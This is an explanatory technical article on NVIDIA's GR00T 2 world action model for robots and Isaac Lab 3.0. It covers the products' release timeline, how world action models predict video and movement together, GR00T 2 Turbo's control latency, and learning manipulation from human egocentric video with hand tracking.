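# NVIDIA's GR00T 2 robot model and Isaac Lab 3.0

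## What NVIDIA announced and the terms needed to follow it

GR00T 2 is a neural network that controls robots. Isaac Lab 3.0 is open-source software in which researchers train and test robots in simulation. NVIDIA, the American chip company, presented the two together on 9 November 2026 at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), an annual research meeting held that year in Austin, Texas. GR00T 2 provides skills, mostly manual ones such as grasping a part, pushing it into a slot and fitting two pieces together. Researchers can use Isaac Lab to improve those skills, train others from scratch and count the failures before trying the skills on a physical robot, where a failure could cause damage.

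Docca (2026) ties both products to a change in how researchers use simulation in NVIDIA's own announcement, *Practice Makes Precise*. For years researchers used simulation mainly to teach robots to walk and hop, but now they also use it for work with small parts, such as meshing gears or connecting cables. NVIDIA also brought several smaller tools to Austin, including new benchmarks, a workflow that turns video of people into simulated robot demonstrations, and EgoHand, a model that reconstructs hand motion in 3D.

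Jim Fan, who leads NVIDIA's robotics research, opened his talk at the conference by joking that winter was coming. 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains that general-purpose reasoning models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now control robots directly, so people who build models only for robots have reason to wonder whether they are still needed. Fan closed by declaring that summer had come, citing GR00T 2. The evidence for his optimism comes mostly from NVIDIA's own experiments, and 易 cautions that these are still some distance from long, stable operation in a complicated factory. NVIDIA planned to release the model's weights and code in December, and on December 1 it again listed GR00T 2 among its open models in a press release from its conference in Washington.

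### When Isaac Lab 3.0 came out

GR00T 2 made its debut in Austin. Isaac Lab 3.0 did not, although some of the coverage gives that impression.

Isaac Lab itself is older than either. In *Isaac Lab*, the paper that describes the framework, Mittal, Guo and colleagues list uses from whole-body control to handling objects with dexterous hands, and they look ahead to a connection with Newton, a newer physics engine (software that computes how simulated objects move, touch and deform). At CoRL 2025 NVIDIA made a beta, or trial version, of Newton available in Isaac Lab, and according to Docca, version 3.0 integrates the two more tightly. On 16 March 2026, at its GTC conference in San Jose, NVIDIA (2026) put 3.0 into early access, letting developers try it before it was finished. NVIDIA released a first and a second beta of version 3.0.0 through its online software catalogue, and the first already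 let users choose among several physics and rendering programs.

At GTC Berlin on 21 October, NVIDIA announced a wider update of its Isaac robotics platform. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026), a Chinese news report from the same day, Isaac Lab 3.0 was already formally available. A week later, 杨 (2026), in *英伟达升级 Isaac 机器人平台，联合思灵推出人形参考平台 Agile ONE SN*, described it as generally available, the software industry's term for a finished product that anyone may use. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*, also lists it among the Berlin additions.

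NVIDIA introduced Isaac Lab 3.0 on 9 November, according to The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026). Docca also uses the verb "introduce" and links to release 3.0.0.

These accounts are consistent if "introduced" doesn't mean "made available for the first time". NVIDIA opened 3.0 to early users in March, announced general availability in October, and presented the 3.0.0 release to the research community alongside GR00T 2 in November. A December article, 智东西's *机器人开始自己学技能，AI帮忙搞研发！具身智能迎来新拐点* (2026), likewise places Isaac Lab 3.0 at Berlin and GR00T 2 at CoRL. It is less clear whether the software NVIDIA called available in Berlin was identical to the 3.0.0 release, though any difference would be small for most users.

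### Plugging in a cable

Docca reports that a company called MicroAGI uses GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables with a robotic arm called the YAM. This task is easy for a person but awkward for a robot because the cable bends, the plug fits only one way round, and an error of a millimetre or two is enough to jam it.

The *policy* is the program that decides how the arm moves. It takes in the latest camera images, the current angles of the arm's joints and an instruction such as "plug the grey cable into the left socket". It then outputs the next movements, such as turning the wrist two degrees, moving forward three millimetres and keeping the gripper shut. Many policies predict a short sequence of movements at once, called an *action chunk*, then take in new images and predict the next chunk. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights.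 Training sets these weights, so engineers don't write out the steps of grasping, aligning and pushing. Training can work in two quite different ways.

One way is to copy. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of the task, performed by a person or a robot. The most directly useful kind comes from *teleoperation*: a person steers the arm by remote control until the plug clicks in, while a computer stores the camera images and the motor commands from each moment. Every moment in the recording then works like an exam question with the answer attached. Given the images and joint angles *o* and the instruction *ℓ*, the operator commanded the movement *a*. In its simplest form, *imitation learning* adjusts the weights of the policy π so as to shrink the average gap between its movement and the operator's:

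loss = average of ‖π(*o*, *ℓ*) − *a*‖² over all recorded moments

Working systems use more elaborate formulas, but the aim is similar. The method's weakness is recovering from mistakes. In the cable example, skilled operators rarely jam the plug, so the recordings contain few examples of freeing it. When the policy drifts slightly and the plug catches on the rim of the socket, the policy has little to copy. Its next movement is worse, which takes it even further from anything in the recordings.

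*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy without showing it the correct movements. The policy tries the task, with some randomness in its movements, and receives a reward when it succeeds, such as one point if the plug seats and zero otherwise. Training then makes the movements that preceded a reward more likely, so that the expected total reward goes up. A policy can therefore learn techniques that no operator showed it, such as wiggling the plug until it slides in. The drawback is that learning can take a huge number of attempts. An untrained arm moving at random might never hit the socket, and even a half-competent one could need many thousands of tries, each of which wears a real plug and requires a person to put the cable back.

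That is the main reason to practise in simulation, where a robot can make many attempts easily and the computer resets the scene by itself. 智东西 describes an NVIDIA project in which a small walking robot called Microduck learned by reinforcement in Isaac Lab, with 4,096 simulated environments running at once. But if a simulated cable is stiffer than the real one, the policy will learn a push that works only on the simulated cable. Researchers call the loss of performance when a policy moves from simulation to a physical robot the *sim-to-real gap*.

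Developers rarely use either method to train a model from scratch. In *pretraining*, they train a model once on a large, varied dataset to give it general abilities. *Post-training* then adapts it to a particular task, robot or goal, and may use imitation, reinforcement or both. MicroAGI, for example, post-trains the pretrained GR00T 2 model by reinforcement learning in simulated environments that it builds and calibrates automatically with Isaac Lab 3.0 and Newton.

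A *robot body*, or "embodiment" in the research literature, is a particular robot's hardware: its arms, hands, joints, cameras and sensors. Commands that plug in a cable with a YAM arm and its simple gripper would not work on a humanoid with five-fingered hands, because its joints are different and in different places, and its cameras view the socket from another angle. *Success rate* is the share of attempts that complete the task, while *progress* also gives credit for the steps completed in failed attempts. If the arm grasps the plug, lines it up and then jams in all ten attempts, its success rate is zero, but a progress score that gave equal credit for grasping, aligning and inserting would be 67%.

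### Why robot data are scarce

The companies that built the first large language models could train them mostly on text that people had already put online. There is no comparable store of motor commands for robots. *GR00T N1* (2025), the paper on the first model in the GR00T line, says that text and image models owe much to training on data from the whole web, while data from real humanoid robots is expensive and slow to collect in quantity.

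Teleoperation data is slow to collect, and extra computing power doesn't speed it up. An hour of recording takes at least an hour of a person's work and an hour on a robot. In practice it takes more, because someone has to reset the scene and discard failed attempts. GR00T 2's pretraining used about 23,500 hours of teleoperation data, according to 易. One operator recording for 2,000 hours a year would need almost twelve years to produce that much.

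The data operators collect is also narrow. A thousand recordings of one arm plugging one type of cable into one type of socket are little help in training a robot to handle a different connector, and the motor commands in them are specific to one robot body. On its page about DreamGen, a method for generating artificial training data, NVIDIA writes that the field's older practice of collecting many more manual demonstrations for each new task and environment "isn't scalable".

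Developers therefore look for substitutes. Video of people at work is more plentiful, but, as 智东西 points out, it does not translate directly into robot movements, because it shows what the fingers did but contains no motor commands. Simulation can produce unlimited images and commands. However, it risks the sim-to-real gap and, according to NVIDIA's DreamGen page, takes a good deal of manual engineering to set up. GR00T 2 is largely a bet on human video, and Isaac Lab is a simulation tool, so the two products address the same shortage in different ways.

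### From GR00T N1 to GR00T 2

According to Rojas, NVIDIA introduced Isaac GR00T in 2024 as a platform for robot models. The company still uses the name GR00T broadly, including for reference designs of complete humanoid robots. On 18 March 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced GR00T N1, the first in a family of numbered models that it would pretrain and release to developers worldwide, who could then adapt them to their own robots.

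NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025), dated 11 June, reports better results than N1 both in simulation and on a physical GR-1 humanoid. It also suggests that the model will follow spoken or written instructions more closely; in the demonstration video, the model moves an apple from a table to a plate. At CoRL 2025, NVIDIA announced N1.6 as "coming soon" and paired it with its own reasoning model, Cosmos Reason. N1.7 reached early access on 16 March 2026, the same day as Isaac Lab 3.0, with a licence for commercial use. The main novelty of N1.7 was its pretraining on video that people recorded with head and wrist cameras, so nobody had to demonstrate every behaviour on a robot first. It was still the working version in late October, when NVIDIA published sample workflows at GTC Berlin. 凤凰网 notes that one of them improves N1.7 by reinforcement learning.

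All these were *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), policies built on a model already trained on images and text. GR00T 2 is a *world action model* (WAM), which builds on a model pretrained on video and learns to predict both how the scene will change and how the robot should move. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* presents WAMs as a way to address a limitation of VLAs, which typically learn to turn images and instructions into movements without modelling how the physical world changes over time.

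In his keynote on 16 March 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, previewed "GR00T N2", a world action model that grew out of a research project called DreamZero and that NVIDIA expected to release by the end of the year. GR00T 2 is very probably the same model, or its finished form, under a shorter name. It has the same type of architecture and is next in the same series, and the planned release of its weights in December fits that schedule. There is also a small precedent for dropping the "N", since both 凤凰网 and 杨 write "GR00T 1.7" for the model that NVIDIA had called N1.7 in the spring, though that may only be journalists' shorthand. NVIDIA traced N2 to DreamZero, whereas Docca describes GR00T 2 as built on Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of models for predicting and generating video. Both can be true, because a team can carry a research idea over to a new base model.

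The match is still inferred from design, timing and naming, so it isn't a reliable basis for performance figures. In March NVIDIA said N2 succeeded at new tasks in new environments more than twice as often as leading VLAs. That figure describes a preview almost eight months older than GR00T 2, and the model may have changed considerably since.

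## World action models: predicting video and movement together

Suppose that, in the cable task, the YAM arm is holding the grey cable a few centimetres from the left socket. From the camera images and the instruction, a world action model (WAM) such as GR00T 2 predicts the next few moments, in which the plug approaches the socket and the cable straightens behind it. Alongside this, it predicts the joint movements that would produce the change. 易 gives the similar example of a part going into a slot, where GR00T 2 has to predict both the arm's path and what happens once the part touches the slot.

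### What counts as a world action model

The VLAs that came before GR00T 2 do not predict the scene. In GR00T N1.5, as NVIDIA describes it, a vision-language model called Eagle converts the images and text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content. A second network uses these embeddings to work out the movements. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on a world action model for humanoids, classifies the N1 models as VLAs and reports that N1.7 took a newer vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, as its base. NVIDIA says GR00T 2 also builds on Cosmos, so the name can be confusing. The Cosmos model in N1.7 interprets images and text, whereas a WAM needs a base that predicts video.

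Developers are still building VLAs. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer and adapts to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

A video generator can produce a convincing clip of a hand plugging in a cable, but it outputs no motor commands. Developers can train it further to output them. For the model in *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), Black Forest Labs started with FLUX 3, which it had pretrained on video, images and audio, with an emphasis on video. The company then adapted it into a world action model with 7 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights).

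Other world models serve as simulators. They take a movement as input and return video of its result, so something else has to choose the movement. NVIDIA has made four models of this general kind, for robots and self-driving cars, from Cosmos3-Nano, a 16-billion-parameter member of its Cosmos 3 family. A Korean summary, *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026), explains that they run in a loop. A policy or a person sends an action, the model generates the next short piece of video, and the policy receives that video as its next observation. The version for two-armed robots produces 48.1 frames a second on one GB300 chip, above the 30 frames a second of ordinary video. NVIDIA cautions in its technical report that researchers still need to verify separately whether the models are good enough for training and testing policies.

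| Kind of model | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action model | Camera images, instruction, joint angles | Movements |
| Video generator | Text or a starting image | Video |
| World model used as a simulator | The current scene and a movement chosen elsewhere | Video of the result |
| World action model | Camera images, instruction, joint angles | Movements and a prediction of the scene |

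A model that learned to predict video in training but skips the prediction when it controls a robot fits the table less neatly, because at run time it produces only movements, just like a VLA. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 6-billion-parameter model whose users can choose, without retraining, between predicting movements alone and predicting them together with the future scene. It would be odd for the model's category to change with that setting. NVIDIA defines a WAM by what it learns, so this model is a WAM in either mode, because predicting the scene shaped its weights.

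That seems the right answer, but it means a buyer can learn from the label how developers trained the model, but not whether it makes a forecast when the robot moves. Some of the advantages that NVIDIA lists for WAMs depend on that forecast. For example, after a failure, developers can inspect the predicted frames to find out whether the model predicted the scene wrongly or chose the wrong movement for a correct prediction, but action-only mode produces no frames to inspect.

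NVIDIA's explainer also describes a milder shortcut, in which the model predicts a compressed representation of the coming change at run time and derives the commands from it, "without ever generating full images". This seems to conflict with the point about inspecting frames, unless developers convert the compressed prediction into images only when they want to look at it.

### From camera image to movement

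The DreamZero paper, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), describes one complete version of the process. "Zero-shot" here means that the robot attempts a task without having had any demonstrations of it. The steps below follow DreamZero's design, with the cable as the example.

**Encoding.** A colour frame of 640 by 352 pixels contains about 676,000 numbers, which is a lot to predict repeatedly. A network called a variational autoencoder therefore compresses the frames into much smaller arrays called *latents*, from which a matching decoder can approximately rebuild the picture. A text encoder converts the instruction into numbers, and a third encoder does the same for the robot's state, such as its joint angles.

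The training recordings show what happened next. During training, the developers mix random numbers, called noise, into both the latents of the future frames and the movements the operator commanded, and the network learns to recover the originals.

Generating movements from random noise solves a problem with simple copying. Suppose the operator steers the gripper round the left side of a hanging cable in half the recordings and round the right side in the other half. A policy that minimises its average squared distance from the operators' movements will steer down the middle and hit the cable. A network that starts from random noise can go left from some starting points and right from others.

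DreamZero uses a form of this procedure called *flow matching*. Let *v* stand for the latents of the future frames and *a* for the recorded movements. Let ε_v and ε_a be random noise of matching sizes, and let *t* be a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture:

v_t = (1 − t) ε_v + t v

a_t = (1 − t) ε_a + t a

At *t* = 0 there is only noise, and at *t* = 1 only the clean recording.

**Removing it with one network.** The noisy video latents and the noisy movements go into a single *diffusion transformer*. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence of items and, through a mechanism called attention, lets its calculation for each item draw on the others. The calculation for the wrist's movement can therefore draw on the predicted position of the plug, and the other way round. The network also receives the context *c*, which consists of the clean past frames, the instruction and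 the robot's state. It outputs two estimates, û_v for the video and û_a for the movements, of the direction that leads from the noise to the clean data. In its standard form, the joint training loss is:

loss = average of ‖û_v − (v − ε_v)‖² + λ ‖û_a − (a − ε_a)‖²

The average is over recordings, noise samples and values of *t*. Developers choose the weight λ, which sets how much errors in movement count against errors in video. Video of a person comes without motor commands, so training on it can use the first term alone.

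Suppose one number in the action chunk records that the operator turned the wrist by 2 degrees, and the noise for that number is −1. At *t* = 0.25, the network receives 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.25. The correct output is 2 − (−1) = 3, the whole distance from the noise to the recorded movement.

**Decoding into an action chunk.** When the robot is working, the model has no recording to start from, so it starts from pure noise and follows its own estimates. With four equal steps and a perfect estimate each time, the wrist value goes from −1 to −0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and then 2 degrees. The same steps remove noise from the video latents. In DreamZero, separate decoders then turn the results into future frames and a chunk of movements.

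Each step requires another pass through the network, so the number of steps largely determines how long the robot waits. Developers therefore try hard to reduce it. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 simulators generate each piece of video in four steps, and *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Chen, 2026) compresses the video-predicting part of a WAM into a planner that needs only one.

The robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next, which is called asynchronous execution. DreamZero stores intermediate results from earlier frames so that it doesn't have to process them again. If predicted frames stayed in that store, errors would accumulate. For example, if the model predicted that the plug would end up 3 millimetres from the socket but it was really 5 millimetres away, the next prediction would start from the wrong position, and the one after that from a worse one. DreamZero avoids this by replacing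 the predicted frames in the store with real camera observations as they arrive.

The N1 models already used a diffusion transformer to generate movements. In GR00T 2, the transformer removes noise from the future video as well as the movements, and the base model learned different things during pretraining.

### What GR00T 2 takes from Cosmos and DreamZero

NVIDIA has published much less about GR00T 2 than about DreamZero. 易 describes a single diffusion transformer that predicts future frames and movements together, but doesn't give its parameter count. Docca says only that the model builds on Cosmos, and an NVIDIA press release of 1 December repeats that description.

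GR00T 2's size could plausibly fall anywhere in the range of the related models below, from 6 to 64 billion parameters. Flex-π has 6 billion, FLUX 3 Action has 7 billion, Chen's model has 14 billion, and the Cosmos 3 family includes versions with 16 and 64 billion.

It is also unclear which version of Cosmos GR00T 2 is built on. 财联社's *英伟达官宣推出全球首款完全开放的全模态物理AI模型NVIDIA Cosmos 3* (2026), a Chinese news-agency report, says that Cosmos 3, launched at NVIDIA's Taipei conference in June, has a mixed-transformer architecture that combines image reasoning, scene generation and action prediction. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, lists Cosmos 3.5 on 21 October, less than three weeks before GR00T 2 appeared. Cosmos 3 fits the timetable better, given how much pretraining GR00T 2 needed, but NVIDIA's robotics team could have had Cosmos 3.5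 before its public release.

Whichever it is, a base like this gives GR00T 2 a head start, because a network trained to predict video has already learned a good deal about how things move. The robotics team can then use its scarce robot recordings to connect those predictions to motor commands.

The link to DreamZero is clearer, because NVIDIA's explainer names that project as the origin of GR00T 2. The explainer also repeats the March claim about N2, that it succeeds at new tasks "more than twice as often" as leading VLAs, so N2 and GR00T 2 are almost certainly the same project. But NVIDIA first made that comparison about two and a half months before it launched Cosmos 3, so if GR00T 2 uses Cosmos 3 or 3.5, its base has probably changed since then.

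NVIDIA reports that DreamZero attempted tasks absent from its robot training data, such as untying shoelaces and ironing. Training on 10 to 20 minutes of first-person video of people, without any motor commands, improved its performance on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers adapted the model to a new robot body with as little as 30 minutes of "play data", recordings of the robot handling objects without following a fixed list of tasks. According to NVIDIA, the model could still attempt new tasks after the move.

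These are small amounts of data by the standards of teleoperation. But they cover only the adaptation of a model that has already been through expensive pretraining, so we can't infer much about the total cost from them. Untying a shoelace once in a demonstration video is also much weaker evidence than a success rate over many attempts.

Early WAMs were also too slow for a robot hand that has to react to a slipping cable. They needed several seconds for each round of prediction, according to NVIDIA. The remedies the company names are fewer denoising steps, asynchronous execution, hardware optimisation and distillation, which means training a smaller or faster model to reproduce the output of a slower one. Together they bring control up to 7 rounds a second, or about 143 milliseconds per round.

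### GR00T 2 Turbo and its 124-millisecond delay

A humanoid that walks around can't always rely on a large computer elsewhere in the building, so NVIDIA made a lighter version of the model, GR00T 2 Turbo. According to 易, it runs on the Jetson Thor, the NVIDIA computer inside the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Each prediction takes about 124 milliseconds, and a separate whole-body controller then carries out the movements at a much higher frequency.

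A delay of 124 milliseconds allows about eight predictions a second. Each prediction contains a chunk of several movements, which the whole-body controller turns into a steady stream of motor commands while keeping the robot balanced. If the controller ran at 500 cycles a second, for instance, it would make 62 adjustments between predictions. With only eight commands a second, an arm would jerk and a walking robot could fall over.

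The chunk also has to last until the next prediction is ready, which takes 124 milliseconds. At 30 planned movements a second, the robot makes almost four movements in that time. A chunk of three would run out before the next one arrived, and the hand would have to stop or continue without a plan. The image used to predict a new chunk is also 124 milliseconds old by the time the chunk is ready, so the chunk's first few movements are out of date. The software has to skip them or join the new chunk smoothly to the old one.

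For an event that nobody could foresee, the wait can be twice as long. Suppose the predictions run back to back and the cable slips just after the camera has taken an image. The current prediction can't take the slip into account. The next one can, but it starts 124 milliseconds later and takes another 124 to finish. The response therefore comes between 124 and 248 milliseconds after the slip, before adding any delay in the cameras and motors. Over that time the hand travels some distance:

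| Speed of the hand | Distance in 124 ms | Distance in 248 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm per second (final insertion) | 1.2 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 10 cm per second (careful approach) | 1.2 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 50 cm per second (brisk reach) | 6.2 cm | 12.4 cm |
| 1 m per second (fast swing) | 12.4 cm | 24.8 cm |

A hand moving at half a metre a second can cover these distances and still arrive in the right place if the socket stays still, because the chunk already describes a path to it. The delay matters when the scene changes in a way the model didn't predict. A plug with only a millimetre or two of tolerance leaves very little room for such changes, so the final push has to be slow, at about a centimetre a second. Even then, a late response could jam the plug.

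The whole-body controller can't fully make up for this. It responds quickly to the robot's balance and joint positions, but if it receives only the planned movements and the socket has moved, it will push the plug towards the socket's old position. Reacting quickly to contact would need force or touch sensing in the fast part of the system, or mechanical give in the wrist.

124 milliseconds is fast enough for picking things up, putting them down and much careful assembly, but too slow for catching a falling object by vision alone. A model that predicts the scene has an advantage because it can prepare for changes that follow a regular pattern. If a conveyor belt carries a part at a steady speed, for example, it can predict where the part will be when the action chunk begins.

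易 reports no success rates for Turbo. The lighter version needs its own test before NVIDIA's published results for GR00T 2 can be applied to it, because making a model faster can lower its quality. When NVIDIA turned a Cosmos 3 driving model into a fast interactive simulator, the image quality fell below the original model's.

### Does predicting the scene improve control?

It isn't obvious that a robot should predict video at all. Most of what is in a video frame, such as the pattern of the tabletop or the reflection on a metal case, has no bearing on how to insert a plug. A model that spends its capacity on these details might do better to concentrate on the movements. The argument that it nevertheless helps runs roughly as follows:

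1. Video shows how objects move, bend and collide, and there is far more of it than of recorded motor commands.
2. To predict such video well, a network's weights have to capture regularities of motion and contact.
3. A model that can predict how the scene should change needs relatively few robot recordings to learn which movements produce that change.
4. Predicting the scene and the movements together keeps the two consistent, so the model less often outputs a movement that couldn't have the intended effect.
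5. Pretraining on still images and text supplies much less of this knowledge, so a WAM should cope better than a VLA with unfamiliar movements.

A captioned photograph of an Ethernet socket can teach a network what the socket looks like and what it is called, but not how the cable pushes back when someone bends it. NVIDIA accordingly says that VLAs can recognise objects and follow instructions but struggle with physical motions that were missing from their training.

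Good video prediction doesn't guarantee accurate physics, however. Chen finds that existing WAMs often predict incorrect motion in open-ended settings, and that the robot then moves incorrectly too. Chen attributes this to base models that weren't optimised for handling objects, and warns that carelessly adding action components for joint training can badly damage a video model's ability to generalise, which is part of its appeal.

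Chen's remedy is to continue pretraining the base on video prediction, using a large collection of manipulation videos with detailed captions, before adding a part that produces movements. The resulting 14-billion-parameter model scores 11.0 percentage points higher than the 64-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 on following instructions in its predicted videos. On physical ALOHA robots, a two-armed research platform, it beats the strongest competing method by 18.5 points on tasks without demonstrations. These results support the idea that better video prediction leads to better control, though the project changed the data, training and architecture together. They also suggest that the size of GR00T 2's base may matter less than how much relevant video it was trained on.

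Depth is another weak point. Most video is two-dimensional, and NVIDIA acknowledges that a robot trained on it may overshoot or stop short even when the predicted picture looks right. A plug five millimetres in front of a socket can look almost the same as one that touches it. To address this, Yan and colleagues' Flex-π predicts 3D geometry and the identity of objects as well as the ordinary picture.

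World action models can fail at turning a forecast into movement. In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took predicted futures that the robot could almost never carry out and used a separate inverse-dynamics model, with its weights unchanged, to work out which movement leads from one view to the next. Success on unfamiliar tasks rose from nearly zero to 47%. The forecasts evidently already contained usable plans that the system had failed to turn into movements.

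This result is encouraging for video prediction, but it undercuts the assumption that joint training automatically keeps the forecast and the movement consistent. It also points to a different bottleneck from Chen's, though both can exist. If a forecast were right 60% of the time and the conversion into movement worked 80% of the time, the robot would succeed in at most about half its attempts unless it recovered from mistakes. Which bottleneck limits a robot may depend on the model and the task.

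Even if forecasting helps, it doesn't have to involve generating video. *SO-101 Bench*, a 2026 benchmark for spatial manipulation, cites two papers from the same year on alternatives that need less computation. *ImageWAM* raises the question of whether WAMs need to generate video or could use image editing instead. *LaWAM* proposes "latent" world action models, intended to make policies efficient while keeping them sensitive to how things move.

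Editing the current image to show the plug in the socket gives the robot a goal with a fraction of the computation needed to generate a full clip. That may well be enough for moving an apple from a table to a plate, because many routes will work. The cable probably needs more, because success depends on steps along the way, such as the angle at which the plug meets the rim and the small movement that frees it when it catches. A compact latent forecast could keep that sequence and leave out the tabletop. NVIDIA's approach already does this in part, because the model predicts compressed latents and needn't turn them into images. But in DreamZero those latents come from an autoencoder for images, so they still carry a lot of visual detail.

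To test whether predicting the scene accounts for the difference in performance, researchers would have to hold other factors constant. They could train three policies of the same size on the same robot recordings. One would start from an image-and-text model, one from a video model without any further video prediction, and one from the same video model with the joint loss described above. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of video pretraining, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of joint prediction.

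NVIDIA's "more than twice as often" figure doesn't separate these effects, because it compares finished systems with different bases and training data. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) say WAMs are hard to compare with one another for a similar reason, because developers tend to change the video model, the training signals, the way video and movements interact and the run-time procedure all at once. Their framework keeps a common base and lets researchers switch between predicting video and movements jointly, video first, movements first, or each separately.

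One of their results comes close to a controlled test of robot-video training. They trained a general video model with 5 billion parameters on more than 10,000 hours of robot video, and also adapted it to predict strictly forwards in time. On LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated tasks, success for the version that predicts video first rose from 68.4% to 97.8%. The overall architecture stayed the same, but the gain combines the effects of the extra video and the forward-in-time adaptation, and every policy in the comparison is a WAM.

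Flex-π can run with or without the forecast using the same weights, which Yan and colleagues describe as a trade-off between speed and success. In full mode, with the forecast, it does up to two to six times as well as the strongest competing methods on precise two-armed tasks. It still runs faster than π0.5, a well-known VLA from Physical Intelligence, so predicting the future needn't make a robot slower than a VLA. But Flex-π also predicts geometry and object identity, so we can't tell from its lead how much ordinary video prediction contributes.

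## Learning from human video

The argument for world action models depends on video being plentiful, and most of GR00T 2's training video shows people at work. Researchers call this video *egocentric* because it is filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task, usually with a head-mounted camera.

Suppose a technician wearing such a camera plugs the grey cable into the left socket. The recording shows where she grips the plug, how she turns it and the small wiggle that seats it. It contains no commands that a YAM arm could carry out. Her elbow is mostly out of frame, and the camera can't measure how hard she pushes or what her fingertips feel. O’Shei (2026) also points out in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that such video lacks the exact motor limits of any particular robot wrist or gripper.

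The differences between human and robot hands are also a problem. A person can turn a plug the right way up by rolling it between thumb and fingers, but a robot with a two-jaw gripper has to turn its whole wrist. Even a five-fingered robot hand has different proportions from a human hand and bends in fewer ways.

People also move faster than teleoperated robots, so *IronMind* (2026), a VLA paper from XPENG Robotics in China, slowed human recordings to match the pace of teleoperation. The footage also needed cleaning because it included long stretches where nobody handled anything and captions such as "pick up mug" on clips of someone letting go of an object.

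### Supplying the missing movements

Joint prediction solves part of the problem. The technician's clip can teach GR00T 2 how a cable straightens and how a plug settles into a socket, using only the video half of the loss. 易 credits this design with making ordinary human video usable and reducing the need for teleoperation. But the clip can't teach the model to turn a prediction into a motor command, so the model has to learn that from other data.

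Hand tracking provides a rough substitute for the commands. Software estimates the hand's position in each frame, and developers treat its next position as the movement to copy. In the simplest form of this rule, which *PointWAM* (2026) describes, the action at step *t* is the state of the hand at step *t* + 1.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, the research behind GR00T N1.7, explain a fuller version. Their software tracks 21 points on each hand and also estimates the movement of the camera. If the technician leans 5 centimetres towards the socket while her hand stays still, the hand appears to come 5 centimetres closer to the camera, and the software has to remove that false movement. With *W*₀ for the wrist's position and orientation in the room at the start of an action chunk, and *W*ₜ for the same quantities at time *t*, the movement to learn is:

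Δ*W*ₜ = *W*₀⁻¹ *W*ₜ

The wrist's movement is measured relative to where it started, and this measurement has the same meaning for a person and a robot. For the fingers, an optimisation procedure finds the robot hand's joint angles that best match the tracked points without exceeding the joints' limits. The hand, made by Sharpa, has 22 independently controlled movements.

When Zheng and colleagues pretrained on wrist movements alone, without finger data, the policies did badly on every task they compared, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Tracking the fingertips helped on some tasks, but small errors could turn into implausible joint angles. Training directly on the joint angles gave the most consistent results.

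Using a handheld gripper avoids having to convert hand movements into gripper movements. A person holds a device with jaws like a robot's and uses it to do the task while sensors record its position and, where available, how far the jaws are open. Researchers often call these recordings UMI data, after the Universal Manipulation Interface design. The data shows what a gripper can hold and how it has to approach, but not how a robot arm should bend to put the gripper there. A person can also reach places that the arm can't.

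### EgoHand and Video to Data

EgoHand is NVIDIA's model for extracting hand movements from single-camera video. It estimates finger pose, hand shape and wrist position from a cropped picture of a hand, according to NVIDIA's paper *EgoHand* (2026). NVIDIA trained it on 14 million images from three sources: about 49 hours of synthetic hands, 63 hours of licensed video from homes and industry, and 16 hours of motion capture, in which several cameras followed tiny markers on real hands. Noitom Robotics, one of the two motion-capture suppliers, opened its HiPHI-Hand dataset to researchers on 10 November, according to 智东西.

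NVIDIA tested the model on three datasets absent from its training. The average errors were:

| Test dataset | Joints, relative to the wrist | Wrist, relative to the camera |
|---|---|---|
| H2O | 13.1 mm | 25.6 mm |
| HOT3D | 18.8 mm | 36.1 mm |
| ARCTIC | 17.2 mm | 23.5 mm |

On H2O, the best competing methods had errors of 17.8 and 30.7 millimetres. EgoHand is more accurate, but its errors are still far larger than the millimetre or two that can jam a plug. The tests also supplied the correct location of the hand in each image, so any errors in finding the hand would add to these.

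Much of the difficulty is in estimating depth, because a single camera can't easily distinguish a small hand nearby from a large one further away. The distance to the hand is *Z* = *f s* / *b*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *b* is the width of the hand's image in pixels and *s* is the real width that image covers. With *f* = 600, *b* = 240 and *s* = 20 centimetres, the hand is 50 centimetres away. If the model estimates *s* as 21 centimetres, it overestimates the distance by 2.5 centimetres.

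A steady error like this does less damage than the table suggests, because the policy learns relative movement. A 10-centimetre reach away from the camera becomes 10.5 centimetres, but the last centimetre before the socket is off by only half a millimetre. Errors that change from frame to frame are worse. When the plug hides the technician's fingertips, which tends to happen just when contact matters most, EgoHand has to estimate their position from what hands usually do.

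People with experience labelling hands preferred EgoHand's results to the labels supplied with Apple's EgoDex dataset on 77% of clips. However, they judged skeletons drawn over 2D video, where depth errors are hard to see. The paper leaves the effect of better labels on robot learning to future work.

Speed also matters because there is so much footage. EgoHand, including smoothing, takes about 11 milliseconds a frame on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip. At that rate, an hour of video at 30 frames a second would take about 20 minutes. Processing 100,000 hours would take about 33,000 chip-hours, which is manageable for a company with thousands of chips, though finding the hands and tracking the camera would add time.

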